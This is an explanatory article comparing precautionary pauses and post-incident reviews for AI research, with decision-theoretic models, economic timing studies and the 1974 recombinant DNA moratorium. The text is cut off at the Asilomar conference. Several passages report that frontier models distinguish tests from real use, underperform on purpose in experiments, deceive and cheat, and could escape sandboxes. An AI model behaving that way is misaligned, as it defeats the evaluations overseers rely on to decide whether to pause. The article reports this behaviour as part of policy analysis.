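# Pausing AI research before there is evidence of harm, and reviewing it after incidents

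## What a precautionary pause and a post-incident review are

A precautionary pause is a mandatory or voluntary halt to research, or to the use of a technology, before the feared harm has occurred or been shown to be likely. In a post-incident review, investigators establish the causes of a harmful event or near miss and recommend changes. Biologists, aviation regulators and, more recently, AI companies and governments have used one or the other, and sometimes both in turn.

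The choice usually arises when someone who knows the work, often a researcher who does it, warns that it could go badly wrong, but nobody has yet been harmed. The evidence may be an argument, an analogy with an earlier accident, or an odd laboratory result. Whoever has authority over the work, perhaps a laboratory head or a government minister, can stop it while people find out more, or let it continue and correct mistakes as they are discovered. Letting it continue is also a decision, though people rarely record it in a dated document.

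A precautionary pause delays results from its first day, whether or not the danger is real. A post-incident review causes little disruption until something happens, but by then the incident has already done its harm. Relying on review can be a good choice when incidents are small and repairable, but it is a poor one when the harm is irreversible, because no later correction can undo it.

### Forms between the two

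Most real decisions fall somewhere between a full stop on a bare warning and an inquiry after a disaster.

| Form | What sets it off | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary pause | A warning, without proof that harm is likely | A decision by whoever ordered or agreed it |
| Moratorium | A warning about a whole field or class of work | A fixed date, or a condition that the field must meet |
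| Threshold-triggered pause | A test that shows a capability or risk on a list drawn up beforehand | Safeguards that reach the promised standard |
| Slower pace | Doubt that safety work is keeping up | Nothing has to restart, because work never stops |
| Pause after an incident | A harmful or near-harmful event whose cause is still unclear | A finding on the cause, and usually a repair |

A restart condition is what someone must show before paused work may resume. Some pauses begin without one, and people who already want different answers argue during the pause about what would count as enough.

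Threshold-triggered pauses are common in AI companies' written plans. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls such promises "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability. The step is usually milder than a pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version the report summarises, has two levels. At "High", where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, the company must have safeguards and security controls in place. At "Critical", where a model could open unprecedented routes to such harm, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

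This arrangement is attractive because people argue about where to stop before they have a valuable model. Its weakness is that a test that fails to detect that a model has crossed the threshold won't trigger a pause. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, and that in some experiments models performed below their true ability.

A pause after an incident is also partly precautionary. Until investigators find the cause, no one knows whether a similar incident will happen again, and someone has to decide whether to continue the work or, in aviation, keep the aircraft flying.

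### Stopping research, stopping training, stopping release

A pause can apply to different stages of the work. The biologists who agreed to the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA suspended certain experiments. Regulators who ground an aircraft stop its use, while engineers continue to study and repair it.

AI adds a middle stage called training, in which developers build a model, a type of computer program, by repeatedly adjusting it on large amounts of data. A late part of training, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for completing tasks. Release means making the finished model available to other people. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as writing and running code. Researchers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model from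 affecting anything outside it.

A ban on release still allows the company to use the model internally. This matters because leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, as Bengio and colleagues note. A halt to training, such as the six-month pause requested in a 2023 open letter, allows existing models to stay in use. Either measure can allow research to continue, including experiments to learn how dangerous a model is.

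Two US government interventions in 2026 dealt with the release of AI models and who could use them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI launched it publicly on July 9. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their capabilities in cyberattack and defence.

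The stage also determines how much a later correction can achieve. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. A pause on an open-weight model can therefore work only before release.

### What a review has to work with

A post-incident review follows an incident, but people disagree about what counts as one. *Name it to tame it*, published by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have led to such harm but has not is an "AI hazard".

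On that definition, a model that escapes its sandbox but touches nothing of value is a hazard. Whether anyone investigates it depends on how the reporting system treats near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and identifies seven features that a designer has to settle. They include who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, how far a risk must have materialised before it counts, and what happens after a report. A review can serve part of the purpose of a precautionary pause only if near misses count, because investigators can then learn from an event before anybody is hurt.

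AI incidents are also harder to investigate than incidents in many other industries. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that responsibility for a harm is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, and the users. Developers also keep much of the relevant information private. A review may therefore establish what a model did and which safeguard failed without explaining why the model did it. That is often enough to fix the safeguard, but it gives less assurance about the next model.

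### False alarms and missed warnings

People deciding whether to act on a warning can mistakenly act when the danger is not real, which is called a false alarm, or fail to act in time when it is real, which is called a missed warning.

An invented example shows why reducing needless pauses tends to increase missed dangers, and vice versa. Suppose a research agency receives 100 warnings over some years, ten of them about real dangers, and its advisers score the evidence behind each. Real dangers tend to score higher, but the scores overlap because some real dangers have thin evidence at first and some groundless fears look well supported. With a low bar for stopping work, the agency acts on nine of the ten real dangers and 40 of the 90 groundless fears. When it raises the bar, it acts on only five groundless fears but also only four real dangers, so it misses six real dangers instead of one.

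| | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low bar for stopping | 1 | 40 |
| High bar for stopping | 6 | 5 |

Lowering the bar catches more real dangers but also causes more needless stops. Whether catching five more real dangers justifies 35 more needless stops depends on how much harm a stop and a disaster each do. Under the low bar, 40 of the 49 stops, more than four in five, were false alarms. Even a sensible policy produces a record like that when real dangers are rare and very harmful.

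To reduce both errors at once, the agency needs evidence that better separates the two groups. The value of information is how much such evidence is likely to improve a decision. Much of this evidence comes from exploration, which means continuing research both for its benefits and for what it reveals about its dangers. Pausing the wrong stage of research can cut off the evidence that would justify ending the pause.

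The errors also differ in how easy they are to see afterwards. A missed warning ends in an accident, but a false alarm is hard to recognize because nothing happens after a pause, whether it prevented an accident or the fear was groundless. Usually, only later research can settle whether a particular pause was a false alarm.

### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers know this dispute as the debate over the precautionary principle. The weak version of the principle, in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It doesn't specify how much precaution to take, and the term "cost-effective" means that the expense of acting still matters.

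The strong version places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists took this position in a statement at the 1998 Wingspread conference, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The statement also calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect. *The Paralyzing Principle*, a 2002 Cato Institute article, traces the strong version back to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 and notes that, unlike the weak version, it is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

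In the best-known objection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because inaction and regulation both create risks. A ban on a line of medical research, for instance, may protect the public from an accident but leave patients without a treatment. If any risk is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle forbids both the research and the ban. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who must investigate hazards. Firms that must demonstrate safety have a reason to study the hazards of what they sell. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the critics' general charge as a dilemma in which the weak reading is vacuous and the strong one is irrational.

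Sachs's defence works better for demands made before sale than for those made before research. Medicines regulators already ask manufacturers for proof of safety before sale, and research continues while the firms gather it. Demanding the same proof before any research begins is close to circular, since the proof would have to come from the research. For frontier AI, even a demand made before release is difficult to meet. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A literal demand for such proof would stop release indefinitely, so a workable pause needs a restart condition that somebody could meet. Those who would welcome an indefinite stop should argue for it openly as a ban.

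### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, risk entrenching ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is sharp in AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly and major legislation takes years.

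Evidence for a warning sometimes appears later. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, said in a Transformer interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to early signs that frontier models deceive, cheat and recognise when they are being tested. Those signs make the concerns harder to dismiss, but they do not show how much damage the behaviour would do outside a laboratory.

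People who accept the dilemma still disagree about whether to act early or wait for more evidence. Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. The paper proposes starting with rules that help people identify and study the risks. Such rules are far less disruptive than a pause, and they would help to reduce both errors.

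The opposite worry is that governments will halt research because of risk estimates that nobody can check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated model, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. The essay also concedes that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late. Its objection is therefore strongest against a costly, open-ended halt justified only by a probability estimate, and much weaker against a short delay for testing.

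*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It proposes preparing now for some risks and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. This relies on safety research advancing fast enough for people to foresee the deferred risks. If capabilities jump, or if tests fail to detect them, people will miss the warning about a deferred risk.

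### Five questions to ask of any pause or review

General principles do not settle how often early warnings are right or how long pauses last, but past cases can help if we ask the same questions about each.

- What did people know at the time? Hindsight makes every missed warning look obvious and every false alarm look foolish, so the fair test is the evidence available on the day of the decision.
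- What did they stop? Experiments, funding, training, release and flights are different things, and a narrow stop may leave most of the work going.
- Who decided? Researchers who halt their own work know it best, and may also judge it kindly. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, a pressure that Bengio and colleagues describe in AI. A government can bind everyone within its borders, but often has to rely on what developers choose to disclose.
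- What did it cost, and what did it gain? The costs include the discoveries that came late. The gains may include better safeguards even where the original fear proved groundless.
- What ended it? A pause may end because someone met a restart condition, because a deadline passed, or because those in charge lost patience, and only in the first of these cases does the restart itself show that the work had become safer.

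## How to weigh a pause against carrying on

The expected harm from carrying on is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, minus what a review would prevent anyway. A pause is better than carrying on if the part of this harm that it prevents is larger than the loss from the delay. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, but they show which quantities matter most.

### The break-even rule

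Suppose someone warns of a harm of size L, which will happen with probability p if the work carries on. Let r be the share of the loss that review and repair would later recover. The expected loss from carrying on is then p·(1−r)·L.

A pause seldom removes the whole risk. People use the time to build a safeguard or fix a known fault, and the work that resumes is still somewhat dangerous. Let s be the share of the risk that the pause removes, c the cost of each month of delay, and T the number of months. The pause saves s·p·(1−r)·L on average and costs c·T, so it beats carrying on with review when

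s·p·(1−r)·L > c·T

Suppose each month of delay is a loss of c = 1, the harm is a loss of L = 1,000, and a six-month pause removes 30% of the risk. The loss from delay is then 6. If review after an incident could prevent 90% of the loss from the harm, the pause saves 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30 when the danger is real, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 6/30, or 20%. If review could prevent only 10%, the pause saves 270 and the break-even chance falls to about 2.2%.

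| Share of the loss that review saves (r) | What the pause saves if the danger is real | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 20% |
| 50% | 150 | 4% |
| 10% | 270 | 2.2% |

So a warning about repairable damage has to be nine times as likely to be right as one about nearly irreparable damage before the same pause makes sense. The share s matters just as much. If nobody has planned how to use the six months and the pause removes only 10% of the risk, the break-even chance in the bottom row triples to 6.7%. If rivals carry on, s may be close to zero.

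The rule also shows where the research agency with 100 warnings should set its bar, which was left open earlier. Lowering the bar caught five more real dangers and caused 35 more false alarms. Each of these 40 extra stops meant a loss of 6, for a total of 240. When review can save only 10% of the loss from a real danger, catching five more avoids a loss of 5 × 270 = 1,350, so the low bar is much better. When review can save 90%, catching them avoids a loss of only 150, so the high bar is better. The agency should therefore sort warnings by how repairable the damage would be, which is often easier to judge than how likely it is, and use the low bar for damage that is hard to repair and the high bar for damage that is easy to repair.

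The rule compares lost lives with lost output, so both have to be in the same unit. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) converts lives to dollars at about $10 million each, the figure US policymakers use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head, and a pause that removed three tenths of that risk would be worth $30,000 a person. To check whether people behave this way, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones uses the figures to argue for spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, which a country could do without a pause.

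### What a pause can teach

Besides making the work safer, a pause can show whether the danger is real, and knowing that can be worth more than the added safety.

Suppose the technology is worth 100 if all goes well, but there is a 5% chance of harm that causes a loss of 1,000, and review could save 10% of that loss. Carrying on is then worth 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 55. Now suppose that a six-month pause allows a perfect test, and that the delay loses 6. In the 95% of cases where the technology is safe, people go ahead and gain 100. In the other 5%, they abandon it and get nothing. The pause is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 6 = 89. If the pause neither teaches anything nor cuts the risk, people face the same gamble six months later, so it is worth 55 − 6 = 49.

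Real tests are imperfect. If a test catches 80% of dangerous technologies and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and people follow its results, the pause is worth 71.5.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Pause six months, learn nothing, cut no risk | 49 |
| Carry on at once | 55 |
| Pause six months and cut the risk by 30% | 62.5 |
| Pause six months with the imperfect test | 71.5 |
| Pause six months with a perfect test | 89 |

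The value of information in this example is 40, the difference between the top and bottom rows. It depends on being able to act on the test's result, and on the result making a difference to which choice is better. If review could save 90% of the loss, carrying on would be worth 95, while the pause with a perfect test would be worth only 89. Even knowing for certain that the technology was dangerous would then make no difference, because its benefit of 100 would equal the loss of 100 that remained after repair.

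A pause can therefore be worse than no pause if it stops the research that would supply the evidence. The six months are worth 89 if use of the technology stops but laboratory testing continues. If the testing stops too, they are worth 49, which is less than the 55 from carrying on. Someone who wants a pause should therefore be able to name the experiment that will run during it.

The experiment itself may be the dangerous part. In this example, the pause would still be worth 66.5 if testing carried half the danger of full use. But the advantage of pausing disappears when a single experiment carries nearly all the risk, as it might with a pathogen that needs to escape only once.

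The exact length of a pause matters far less than whether the safety work done during it reduces risk. Suppose there is no test, and each six months of safety work removes 30% of the remaining risk. A pause of six months is then worth 62.5, twelve months about 66, eighteen months 66.6 and two years 65.2. After the first year, misjudging the best length by six months makes almost no difference.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

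Economists worked out the general form of this result while studying whether to develop wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied a similar problem. If people may later learn how valuable the land is in its natural state, leaving it alone for now has extra value, because only those who have waited can use what they learn. This holds even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the worked example, it is the 40-point difference between the useless pause and the perfectly informative one.

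This result depends on a condition that people often overlook when they cite it in favour of delay. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a valley, which biologists can study without a dam, but much less so for a new technology, where some of the evidence comes only from building it. If people can discover the danger only by doing the work, waiting has no quasi-option value, and the better course may be to start small.

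*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some of the standard conclusions need changing when the choice is how much to do rather than only whether to do it, as it is whenever research could be slowed instead of paused. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

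A pause can also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, for example when firms have bought equipment with only one use. If a research team disperses during a moratorium, the loss is similar, and a fixed monthly cost c does not include it.

### When the possible harm is ruin

Some people reject this method for the worst harms. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, separate ordinary harm from ruin, a total loss with no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. They measure harm as total destruction over time, so they count ruin as infinite harm because it lasts for ever. An infinite harm multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

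Their other argument is that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. A risk of one in 10,000 looks reasonable to take once, and by the same reasoning it looks reasonable to take again. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. Review cannot help, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. They write that learning from disasters after the fact "guarantees extinction" in ruin problems.

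The point about review is right, and the break-even rule can account for it by setting r to zero. The point about repetition depends on the risk staying the same each time. If people learned enough from each round of work to halve the next round's risk, the total chance of ruin over any number of rounds would stay below one in 5,000. Whether a field learns that fast is a factual question worth asking anyone who proposes to carry on.

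Treating harm as infinite makes the rule hard to use. If L is infinite, every pause passes, however short the pause and however small the danger. But the pause leaves 70% of the risk in place, and 70% of infinity is still infinite, so by this calculation the world is no better after the pause than before. Taken literally, the argument supports never resuming, and gives no reason to prefer a six-month pause to a six-day one. If stopping the research also carries some chance of infinite harm, for example from a pandemic that the research would have prevented, both choices are infinitely bad and the calculation can't rank them.

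Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that is systemic and irreversible, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, because they consider nuclear energy's harm comparatively limited and well understood. Anyone who disagrees about the crops will disagree over whether they could really cause a worldwide collapse. The dispute is then about whether there is a risk of ruin at all, rather than how likely it is, and people need evidence about mechanisms to settle it. If they can show such a mechanism, even a very small p can justify a long pause, because L is enormous and r is zero. This holds without treating the loss as infinite.

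### Risks on both sides

Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids both action and inaction. He argues that it still seems to give guidance because people ignore some of what matters. They dislike losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and they overlook the effects of the regulation itself.

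Each of these habits distorts a particular term in the rule. Someone who thinks only about how bad the accident would be has in effect set p to 1. Loss aversion makes c look small, because patients do not feel the loss of a treatment that nobody has invented yet. But the habits can also work against caution. People may underrate a danger with no precedent because it does not come easily to mind, and a company about to release a product feels the delay as a loss. Sunstein's list is therefore a reason to write down both sides of the comparison, but it does not imply that the answer will favour carrying on.

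Steel replies that the charge of paralysis applies only to a badly specified precautionary principle. Steel builds each version of the principle from three parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be), and a recommended precaution. A usable version must also be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. It is consistent if it does not recommend against its own precaution, and efficient if it prefers the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

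A version of the precautionary principle might forbid work whenever there is a credible mechanism by which it could start a pandemic. If halting a vaccine programme could also, by a credible mechanism, allow a pandemic, that version forbids the halt too and fails the consistency test. It might pass with a stricter knowledge condition that only one of the two dangers meets, or with a narrower precaution, such as moving the riskiest experiments to a safer laboratory. The test answers Sunstein's objection that the principle forbids everything, since a version that passes can't do that.

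However, consistency doesn't show how large a risk from pausing is too large, whereas the arithmetic does. With a 5% chance of harm, review that prevents 10% of the harm, and a pause that removes 30% of the risk, the pause comes out ahead by 13.5 − 6 = 7.5. An increase of just 0.83 percentage points in the chance of some other, equally bad harm from the delay would cancel that advantage. Steel's tests are most useful for rejecting bad arguments before anyone starts estimating.

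### Economic models of AI timing

Economists usually worry that new technology arrives too slowly. Gans (2024) notes that the call for a pause on AI comes from the opposite worry, and treats such a pause as regulation before harm occurs. Several models now estimate how fast AI should be introduced. Their results range from launching almost at once to spreading adoption over more than half a century, and each result depends mostly on one or two assumptions.

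#### How much is extra wealth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In the simplest version of its model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and people each consume about $40,000 a year.

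With a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a ceiling (a "risk aversion coefficient" of 2 in the standard formula), society should use it for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, and society should stop using the AI at once under either assumption. As Jones acknowledges, both risk figures are invented for illustration. They differ by one percentage point, and nobody can currently measure the real risk that precisely.

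In a second version, the extinction risk comes only once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for growth of 10% a year.

| Risk aversion coefficient | AI leaves death rates unchanged | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both concern whether people survive, and wealth can't substitute for either once wellbeing is near its ceiling. Without the medical gains, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1% at a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

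Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting lowers the risk, which is the s in the break-even rule and the purpose of most proposed pauses. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had stopped at the best nearby answer and missed better ones further away, and that for some settings a pause was better than none. This is a small reason to be cautious about relying on any single output from such models.

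#### Does waiting teach anything?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the chance of disaster times the chance of being unable to switch back times the resulting loss. This is close to the break-even rule, with 1−r replaced by the chance of being unable to switch back.

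In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous, and after 20 such years it is about 8%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because they assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when people misuse it.

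These long waits depend on the assumption that Hanemann found in Arrow and Fisher, that evidence keeps coming in while society waits. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the chance of a disaster, and so the speed of learning, does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also say that if early adoption helps people learn, experimenting in a few sectors may be justified. Their result supports holding back the most dangerous uses while others go ahead, which is much narrower than a halt to research.

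#### Who is dying in the meantime?

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the main drawback of delay is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might have saved many of them. Suppose people alive today have 40 more years on average, and a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

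Bostrom then allows safety work to reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and k the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. People should wait until that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 19%. The wait is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%, and there is no wait if it starts below 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk reaches 3.4%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little while people keep dying.

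Further versions add a preference for earlier benefits, better quality of life after launch, and reluctance to gamble. These lengthen or shorten the waits but usually don't make them very long. The timing of the pause matters more. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the finished system, and then to slow as they use up the easy improvements. In many of the scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. If tests are available, the best plan is to launch when the system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing, without setting a date. This is the same as the threshold-triggered pause, although Bostrom argues mostly against delay.

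The burst of safety progress is an assumption, and no measurement supports its size. Without that burst, there is much less reason to hurry towards the finished system, and pausing earlier looks better. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The 97% calculation fits the description of a case for speeding up better than the later models do, because they include a pause before deployment, but a reader who comes away with the headline number will have learned to accept enormous risks.

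Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, and two of them fit into the break-even rule. If a pause halts training while computer chips and algorithms keep improving, progress could be explosive when it ends, in which case s would be negative. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban. In the worked example, the pause that cuts the risk by 30% is worth 62.5, against 55 for carrying on. If that pause has a one-in-ten chance of never ending, so that the technology's benefits never arrive, its value drops to about 55.7. This removes nearly all of its advantage, which is a strong argument for writing the restart condition before the pause begins.

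### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a value for p, and for a new danger there may be no defensible one. Averaging guesses does not help much. If two equally trusted advisers say 0.1% and 10%, the average is about 5%, almost all of it from the higher guess. Anyone can then bring about a pause by naming a large enough number. Requiring a well-supported estimate first brings back the evidence dilemma. The record of which early warnings proved right can provide a starting estimate, but only for dangers that resemble past ones.

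It is often easier to work out how likely harm must be to justify a pause than to estimate how likely it is. In the example, that threshold is 2.2%, and people who can't agree on an estimate may still agree on whether the chance of harm is above or below it. When they can't, the other terms can sometimes settle the question. A one-month pause to run a specific test delays research so little that almost any credible danger justifies it, while an open-ended halt with no plan of work is hard to justify even when the chance of harm is high.

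Disagreement about whose losses count is harder to resolve, because no experiment can settle it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, though he says in the comments on the LessWrong version that he would not defend this stance as the correct one. The choice makes a large difference. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom gave weight to all possible future people and showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Jones finds that the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on what AI brings. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% in one case where it also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

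People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom notes that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. A single figure for c hides this difference because it averages the effect of a month's delay on a dying patient with its effect on a healthy student.

Governments can do something about the version of this problem that companies face. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that would bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and they may start with the sectors where it does most harm to others. Under the break-even rule, a developer that would bear a tenth of the loss but all of the cost of delay would not find the six-month pause worthwhile until the chance of harm reached 22%, compared with 2.2% for society as a whole. If the chance of harm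 is between those figures, a developer acting in good faith can calculate correctly and still carry on when it should stop.

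## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. The work had harmed nobody, and several of the signers were leaders in the field and stood to lose from a delay. Scientists kept to the moratorium for seven months, until a conference replaced it with safety rules.

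### The experiment that started it

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course that June. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the course, telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus's genes into something that could live in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment in the autumn (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

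There was little evidence either way. Some early polio vaccine had contained the tumour virus SV40. About 100 scientists reviewed tumour viruses in January 1973 and found no sign that cancer rates had changed among the several million people who received that vaccine. This was reassuring about the virus, but it didn't show what would happen if a gut bacterium carried its genes.

Meanwhile the technique had become much easier. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Herbert Boyer described experiments with it at a conference in June 1973, and the scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were by then requesting plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each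 other) for the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, so his restraint alone was no longer enough to prevent it.

### What scientists agreed to defer

In a letter to the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
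- Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The scientists who called for the moratorium asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that they kept the list of experiments to be paused short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

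The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They set no end date, but called for an international meeting in early 1975. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines.

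The moratorium annoyed some scientists. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained in print, partly because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the call for a moratorium and so appeared to ban Anderson's long-running research. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone still observed the moratorium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop Type 1 experiments that were already under way.

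### The Asilomar conference

About 140 scientists from 13 countries, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Another group, considering DNA from animals and plants, found that the experiments it thought most hazardous were also the most likely to show whether the hazard was real.

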